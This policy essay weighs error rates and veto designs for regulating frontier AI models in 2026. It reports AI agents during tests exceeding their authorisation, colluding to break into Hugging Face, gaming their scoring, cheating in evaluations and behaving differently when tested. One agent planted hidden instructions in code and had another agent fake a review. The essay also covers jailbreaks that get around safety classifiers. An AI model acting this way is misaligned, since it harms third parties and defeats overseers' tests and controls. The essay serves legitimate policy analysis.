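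In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range so far, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the range and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it. The test can still identify weaker models, but it cannot show which is more dangerous when two models always succeed.

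Real attacks could be harder or easier than this one. The simulated company had no human defenders, AISI had turned off some of the standard Windows protections, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a shortcut. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes a British cybersecurity official as saying the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But bigger budgets, better tools or a human guide might have improved the models' performance, and AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a fair description of what the models can do, but the danger to a company with good defenders could be lower.

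AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so a regulator would have to judge separately how well those work. In February 2026 AISI described an automated way to defeat the safeguards of even the best-protected systems. Anthropic argued in November that counting how often a model refuses harmful requests can miss what happens later in a long conversation, according to Business Standard. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

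Sometimes a developer cannot tell whether its own model has crossed a danger threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The Zero Energy results resemble that description, but AISI published them about three months after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. A regulator deciding in August would have had to approve or refuse the model on weaker evidence, or wait for a harder test.

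### Harm before release

Carpenter and Ezell observe that an unapproved drug can sit on a company's shelf with little risk that anyone will steal it and use it for something else. An AI model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, and thieves who copy its weights can run it themselves.

In July 2026, AI agents taking part in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are models set up to carry out long tasks by themselves. METR's investigation, published in August 2026, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

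On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that it had set up incorrectly, some as early as April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that one of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Another was an internal model, so a rule covering only public releases would not have applied to it.

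AISI caused a similar incident two days earlier. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one cyber test. Most of those runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the rest involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, according to Willison, a software developer who wrote about the incident, an agent tried to slip hidden instructions into someone else's software project, then had a second agent pretend to have reviewed the code. AISI's security staff discovered the incident when their monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network.

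AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters to measure what a capable attacker could do with the models. Willison found the attacks unsurprising under those conditions. The attacks are weak evidence of how often the public versions would do the same, but they show that a more realistic test can also be more dangerous. Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, the people these agents targeted had not agreed to the risk.

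AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI resumed most of its testing after tightening internet access and starting to monitor tests as they ran. Simulated targets are safer and can still be informative. In September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which hide malicious code in software that others install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) puts the rate at 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

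A veto on release would not have prevented the July incidents, because they happened during testing. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) accepts that risks now appear earlier, during development, although AISI says it does not want to impose requirements on developers. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a stricter system modelled on the approval of airliners. Any company planning a training run above a certain amount of computing would first need permission, based partly on its security measures. During training, the regulator would set the requirements for release and the company would plan tests to show that the model meets them. After training, the company would run the tests, and the regulator would check the results before allowing release.

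Requiring approval before training has a precedent in the FDA's power to block a new drug's first human trial. But nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it, so the regulator would mostly be judging the company's precautions. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that a threshold based on computing power might fail to exempt safe models, whose developers would then bear the cost of the process for no benefit.

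It is also unclear how many of the July breaches such a system would have stopped. OpenAI believed its agents were isolated, so an inspector would have had to find a flaw the company had missed. The AISI incident involved a government evaluator, so a regulator that tests models itself would need somebody to check its security.

### Why the error rates are still unknown

Evaluators have no sound way yet to calculate how sensitive these tests are to catastrophic harm, because they have no catastrophic models to try them on. They measure dangerous abilities instead. Hong and colleagues could calculate how likely their trial was to detect a dangerous ability, but not how often that ability would lead to a disaster, which also depends on who uses the model, what they want and how well others defend themselves.

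The false alarm rate is also unknown, because nobody learns whether a withheld model would have been safe, just as nobody learns this about a refused drug. A year of use without disaster is some evidence that a model is safe, but its filters may have prevented the harm. AISI found cheating in 14% of runs, but this does not mean that a test gives the wrong answer about 14% of models, because evaluators may catch the cheating or the model may also be able to do the task honestly.

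Different tests can share the same weaknesses, so running more of them helps less than it might seem. METR and AISI both face cheating and limited budgets, and both can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of. If one of them underestimates a model, the other is therefore more likely to underestimate it too.

A positive result can still be useful. At the error rates given for Hong and colleagues' trial, a flag would multiply the odds that a model has the doubling effect by about seven, while a pass would change them much less. Similarly, the two Astra models' success on Zero Energy is strong evidence that they can attack a fairly secure network, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failure there is much weaker evidence that it could not do so with more time, money or human help.

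## Frontier models held back in 2026, and the dispute over a regulator's veto

No American law in 2026 gave a regulator the power to approve AI models before release. But in June, a government order led Anthropic to withdraw its newest model from all its customers, and OpenAI agreed to offer its own newest model to only a few companies. Both happened within a month of an executive order that explicitly ruled out compulsory approval.

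### An order that ruled out licensing

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which is mostly about cyberattacks. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, whom officials help to choose. The order explicitly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

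BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had wanted 14 days. The 30-day period comes before release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer.

The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, so the framework did not exist when the government intervened in June. Officials finalised it in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

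### The Fable 5 shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strict safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of vetted organisations could use it to defend computer systems. On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department required an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

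The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities when the company gave them the same tasks. It also reports that every model tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

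Anthropic argues that the researchers had only reached its safety margin. Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Some jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around the safeguards, unlock only these borderline requests. Others unlock one harmful ability, and the worst, which Anthropic calls universal, unlock a whole class of harmful abilities. Nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by the end of June.

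On the public evidence, the shutdown looks like a false refusal, at least for the reason given. If the method revealed nothing that weaker models could not do, the shutdown protected nobody. Anthropic also considers it probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks. If so, a minor jailbreak is almost as likely to turn up in a well-protected model as in a badly protected one, and finding it barely changes the odds that the model is dangerous. *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (ypyl, 2026) summarises the company's warning that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases.

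Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back. The company says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong, but the department did not publish its own assessment. Officials also had reason to worry about the model behind the safeguards. In July, Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against real targets in an AISI test run with the developer's filters turned off. The shutdown would have been easier to defend if the Amazon method had unlocked similar abilities.

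The Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after about 18 days. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. That wording suggests a power to approve models, although the June order disclaims one. Fortune (2026) adds that Lutnick spoke of ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests, a much vaguer test than safety.

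Anthropic restored access with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon method more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so users regained access but face more wrong refusals. Anthropic does not say how often this happens.

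The arithmetic behind the basic approval rule can also justify refusals that do little harm. Fable 5 hands a blocked request to an older model, Opus 4.8, so a user whose harmless request is blocked loses only the difference in value between the two answers. If that difference is 1 and a harmful answer does damage of 1,000, the classifier should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Nearly all the blocked requests will then be harmless.

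### What 18 days cost

NDTV Profit calls the shutdown commercially costly, and IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* reports investors' warnings that it gave Chinese developers time to catch up. Neither report gives a figure for the loss, and Anthropic's account and Lutnick's statements include no estimate of the harm avoided.

In an invented example, Fable 5 is worth $10 billion a year more than the models people used instead, so eighteen days without it cost about $0.5 billion. To justify that cost, the shutdown would have to lower the chance of a $1 billion cyberattack by 50 percentage points, or the chance of a $100 billion attack by half a point. The first reduction is very unlikely but the second is at least possible, so the judgement depends on how bad an attack the officials had in mind, which they did not say.

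Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that delay is especially expensive for AI developers because they earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up. (He notes that the essay does not give OpenAI's views.) If rivals take four months to catch up, an 18-day delay uses up about 15% of that time. Philipson and colleagues could treat most of a delayed drug's sales as postponed, but the developer of a delayed AI model permanently loses the sales from its best weeks.

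However, a developer's loss differs from society's. Some of Anthropic's customers presumably paid a rival for a slightly worse model, which hurt Anthropic much more than it hurt them. A delay that applied to every developer would harm users more, because they would have nobody to switch to.

### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners

OpenAI faced a milder restriction two weeks after the Fable 5 order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick on 24 June. Two days later OpenAI announced the model in three sizes, Sol, Terra and Luna, for a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that the government had asked for the limit, that OpenAI had shared the partners' names with the government, and that it planned a general release within weeks.

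Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) describes something closer to a veto. OpenAI had planned to stagger the launch, but the restrictions were more severe than it expected, with government approval required for each customer and a limit of around 20 partners. Officials supported a wider release unless further testing raised concerns.

OpenAI found no clear reason in its own tests to hold GPT-5.6 Sol back. The model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack in Chromium and Firefox, but it did not put together a complete working attack by itself, which kept it below the "Critical" level in OpenAI's safety rules. The company also used more than 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks. It admitted that thresholds like "Critical" cannot capture every way people might use a model, and gave that uncertainty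 as one reason for a phased release.

OpenAI objected that the limit kept the best tools from ordinary users and from the people who defend computer networks. The second objection is more serious, because defenders who get a model late may take longer to fix weaknesses, which can make a successful attack more likely. OpenAI did not estimate the harm from such delays, and the request came with no official estimate of the harm it would prevent.

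It is unclear how voluntary the arrangement was. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. OpenAI had just watched the government disable a rival's product, which gave it good reason to agree. But according to Axios' source, OpenAI had been working with officials on the launch since before the Fable 5 shutdown, so fear of a similar shutdown cannot be the whole explanation.

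### A developer's own refusal

OpenAI later held a model back on its own judgement. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

As far as outsiders can tell, this refusal is better grounded than the restriction on Fable 5. The tests concerned the model's own conduct, which was the problem in July when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A company is also reluctant to give up the income from a finished product. But outsiders cannot check the results, and the reports include no estimate of the lost benefit or the harm avoided.

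OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer can stop a release without a regulator, but not that developers generally will. OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after Hugging Face, and another company with a similar result might have kept quiet. A regulator that could see only the finished model might have missed the fault, which OpenAI found in months of internal use, so access to a developer's own tests could be more useful than a short official test before release.

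### Later releases in Europe

The nearest parallel to the drug lag is the delay between AI product launches in the United States and in the European Union. Several well-known products reached Europeans months after they reached Americans.

| Product | United States | European Union | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | About 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months |
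| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months |

These cases attracted attention because they were late, so their average delay would mean little. Wardell and Lasagna could count every new drug in nine areas of medicine, including those that reached America first. A comparable study of AI would have to include the many models that developers could use in Europe on the day of the American launch.

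The European gap also has a different cause, because the EU's AI Act does not require approval before a company releases a general-purpose model. Google postponed Bard after Ireland's data protection regulator complained that it had not received enough information, and Meta paused its plans after the same regulator objected to training on users' posts. Apple blamed a competition law. Companies can therefore delay a product because they are unsure what the law requires, even where no regulator has a veto. Stern similarly found that the first medical device of a new kind was delayed by months, mainly because nobody had settled what evidence it needed.

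Nobody knows how much Europeans lost. Most of these products were convenient but not vital, and people could use competing ones. European rules may also have brought some benefit, since Google and Meta changed how they handled personal data before launching. The June restrictions differed because they held back the most capable models, and they held back Fable 5 in every country at once.

### For and against a veto

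Several prominent people in the field want some form of approval for AI models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in June for an agency modelled on aviation regulation, with the power to block dangerous models. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded body that would review models for up to 30 days, at first voluntarily and later by law. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, called in October for approval like the FDA's.

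These proposals require different amounts of trust in the companies. Under Hassabis's plan, the reviewers would depend on funding from the firms they review. The FDA has had a similar arrangement since 1992, but Congress sets the terms of its fees, and the agency's staff are public officials. A body that companies could stop funding would find it harder to refuse them.

One argument for a veto is that the companies' promises guarantee little. In a September letter to the Senate, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and other organisations asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits (ARI, 2026). The letter cites the summer's incidents, in which models attacked outside systems during tests. Audits are more likely than a veto to catch dangers that arise during testing, but a veto gives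 companies a reason to cooperate with auditors, as it does in drug trials.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, similarly argued in 2024 that the FDA's control over market access matters largely because it makes companies produce information they would not otherwise collect. This is a better argument for a veto than the number of products a regulator refuses. The argument is weakest when the regulator doesn't know what information to ask for, as is still partly the case with AI.

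Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two advocates of light regulation, wrote in 2023 that licensing would slow useful products and protect large companies from smaller rivals. They preferred to apply existing laws to particular harms. Evidence on medical devices supports their point about small companies, many more of which entered the market once the FDA loosened its rules. This point matters less for the most expensive models, which few small companies could afford to train even without licensing. Existing laws also work poorly against harms too large for a company to pay for.

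Ball accepts that the risks are real and that the government had to act, but he objects that it set up a licensing system in practice without knowing what a company must do to get a licence. He argued in June that officials would therefore refuse whenever a developer asked to release a strong model to the public. That was too pessimistic, because they approved Fable 5 within three weeks, but they did so after private negotiations, so the next developer still could not tell what would be enough.

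Ball also argues that nobody can work out how to make models safe without releasing them widely. Fable 5 partly supports this, since its safeguards improved after researchers at another company attacked them. The same evidence can also support a cautious launch, because a few hundred expert attackers may find more jailbreaks than millions of ordinary users. Ball also worries that limited releases put the best models in the hands of people who already have power, including the government. A veto has this drawback even when the refusals are correct.

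The libertarian Cato Institute considers the FDA's system deeply flawed but prefers it to the government's handling of Fable 5 in June. The FDA must give technical reasons tied to specific risks, and Congress has defined the agency's powers. In the Fable 5 case, the government relied on verbal evidence, used an export law that nobody expected it to apply, and offered no formal way to contest the decision. Cato fears that officials could use such powers to punish companies they dislike.

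That fear has some basis. In March the Defense Secretary labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation usually applied to firms linked to foreign adversaries, and the company was still fighting him in court when the Fable 5 order came. The Commerce Department also restrained OpenAI, which had no such dispute, so hostility to Anthropic does not explain everything. Because no reasons were published, outsiders cannot tell how much that hostility contributed to the difference in treatment.

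Ball and Cato agree with many supporters of regulation that Congress should replace the June practice with written law, but they disagree over how much that law should let officials block.

### The bills before Congress

Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which over half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice. President Trump still opposes measures that might hinder the industry. In September he and the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord on internal and external safety audits, but it is voluntary (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). The federal bills were still proposals in early December.

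| Measure | Who could stop a model | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (in force) | Nobody, under the order itself | The developer may release it |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, by recommending changes before release | The developer may release it once the time runs out |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | The developer may carry on |
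| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The developer may carry on |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, by a ban | The ban stays in place |

The American AI Security Act comes closest to drug approval. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, and to information about its training and tests, before release and again after a substantial modification. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed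 the deadline.

The bill would let officials demand changes, so it is much stronger than the June order. But its automatic release, like that in the 1938 drug law, means the public bears the risk if the reviewer is slow or understaffed.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June, relies on audits and incident reports instead of routine approval. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". That power would cover development and internal use as well as release, so it could in principle apply to the kind of model that did damage in July. Requiring the risk to be "imminent" is a weakness, because an unreliable test may give officials a reason to doubt a model long before they can show that disaster is close.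 Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan has been rewriting the bill to expand incident reporting and to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

Anthropic has circulated a bill that would set an even higher bar for halting a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. No other agency could suspend the model.

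Such a rule would probably have prevented the Fable 5 shutdown, since the Amazon report showed nothing close to a billion-dollar risk. It could also have made it very hard to stop a model whose danger was only plausible. Under the basic rule, a 1% chance of a loss 1,000 times the benefit easily justifies refusal, but a judge might not call a 1% chance foreseeable. Anthropic's bill would also give officials less power than the agency Amodei described in June would have had, because they would have to prove their case in court before stopping anything.

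In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest in the other direction with a bill that would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without permission. Present models already do some of each, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on how an official or a court combined the criteria. Of these measures, only this bill would keep a model off the market if officials did nothing.

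*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper from November, proposes rules that borrow from nuclear and laboratory safety. Government scientists and security agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies with full access to their models and facilities. Models for high-risk military and intelligence work would need independent testing before use, and companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil penalties.

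Under the paper's proposal, the examiners would have no general power to block a release. They could still look at a model while its developer was building it, which would address the weakness that the July breaches exposed. Examiners who spend years inside one company may come to see things its way. The FAA had a related problem when it relied on Boeing's employees to check the 737 MAX, although these examiners would work for the government.

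States have moved faster. In the summary *United States*, Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists California's law, which has been in force since January and makes large developers publish safety plans and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws would reveal more information, but they do not require approval before release.

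### Which mistakes each design prevents

The proposals combine a small number of features, and each one trades one kind of error for another.

| Feature | Error it reduces | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline with automatic release | Delay | False approval when reviewers run out of time |
| Published criteria | Delay and deterrence loss | False approval of a model built to pass |
| Risk tiers | Delay and false refusal of ordinary models | False approval of a model in too low a tier |
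| Staged release | Harm from a false approval | Delay for everyone outside the first group |
| Monitoring and withdrawal | Harm from a false approval | Harm done before anyone acts, or a needless withdrawal |
| Appeal | False refusal | Longer use of a harmful model, if it stays on sale meanwhile |

A deadline protects developers from a regulator that always wants more evidence, and the FDA's experience shows that officials respond to one. The question is what happens when they miss it. Take the earlier example of a test that catches 91% of harmful models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If the regulator misses the deadline for one model in ten, and those models go out unreviewed, the share of harmful models it stops falls to

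0.9 × 91% ≈ 82%.

If the chance of harm is 1% beforehand, the odds of harm in a released model rise from about 1 in 990 to about 1 in 500, which is too high if the possible loss is 1,000 times the benefit.

The risk is plausible. Ball reported in June that officials had fired the new head of CAISI within days of hiring him, and that its staff had reportedly been under orders to stop work for much of the crisis. Automatic release after a missed deadline is reasonable for a model that would be acceptable without review, but not for one that is safe enough only if it passes a test. In the second case, a law could instead give reviewers a fixed extension and make them explain the delay to Congress.

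Stern's study of devices and Henry and Ottaviani's model both suggest that published criteria do the most to reduce needless delay. The June order instead relies on a classified threshold. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets this threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres assess the standards and that another agency publish the qualifications for trusted partners.

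Her proposal would add a step to each review, which she considers manageable because the centres already hold government contracts and have secure facilities. It leaves the final decision with the agencies. Some secrecy is necessary, since a published test would show developers how to pass it and might help attackers. A regulator could publish the level of ability that matters and keep the test questions secret. It would also have to revise that level often, as Ball thinks a standard written in June might be useless by September.

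Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on one part of such a standard, a common score for jailbreaks. The score would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on the first measure. Companies have an interest in scores that keep their products on sale, so a regulator should check the scoring.

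Tiers spare ordinary models from review, but somebody has to assign each model to one. Boeing's failure to class a false activation as catastrophic is a warning against leaving this to the developer. Size is easier to test than danger, and the framework behind Anthropic's bill, as Baker Botts describes it, would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A smaller developer with a dangerous model would be exempt, which matters more if models with published weights trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months.

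Staged release suits cyber risks unusually well. Giving a model first to people who defend networks lets them repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tool, which reduces the damage if someone later misuses the model. Anthropic limited an earlier Mythos model to selected companies in April for this reason. A small preview is less useful for discovering misuse, because trusted partners are the least likely to attempt it. OpenAI could learn from its first partners whether the safeguards obstructed legitimate work, but it needed hired attackers to test whether they prevented misuse.

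Monitoring and withdrawal work quickly when the developer runs the model on its own computers. The Fable 5 shutdown showed that a company can remove a model from worldwide use within hours. It also showed that withdrawal can be crude, since an order about foreigners cut off Americans too. Crowell & Moring describes a planned bill from Representative Ted Lieu that would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. This power would limit a disaster that develops slowly, but could do little about one that is over in an hour or about a model whose weights are already on other people's machines.

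The right to appeal matters most to companies that officials dislike, but appeals have to be fast. A refused drug may still be worth selling after two years in court, whereas a frontier model may be out of date after six months. The dispute over Anthropic's supply-chain label gives some idea of what to expect. One court refused to suspend the label, another paused it, and the case itself was still open in July. It would help to have a short deadline for the judge's ruling and a rule on whether the model can stay on the market until then. If a product stays on sale during an appeal, its maker has a reason to keep arguing, as the FDA found with ineffective drugs. If a model is kept off the market, the developer has a reason to hurry and officials have a reason to delay.
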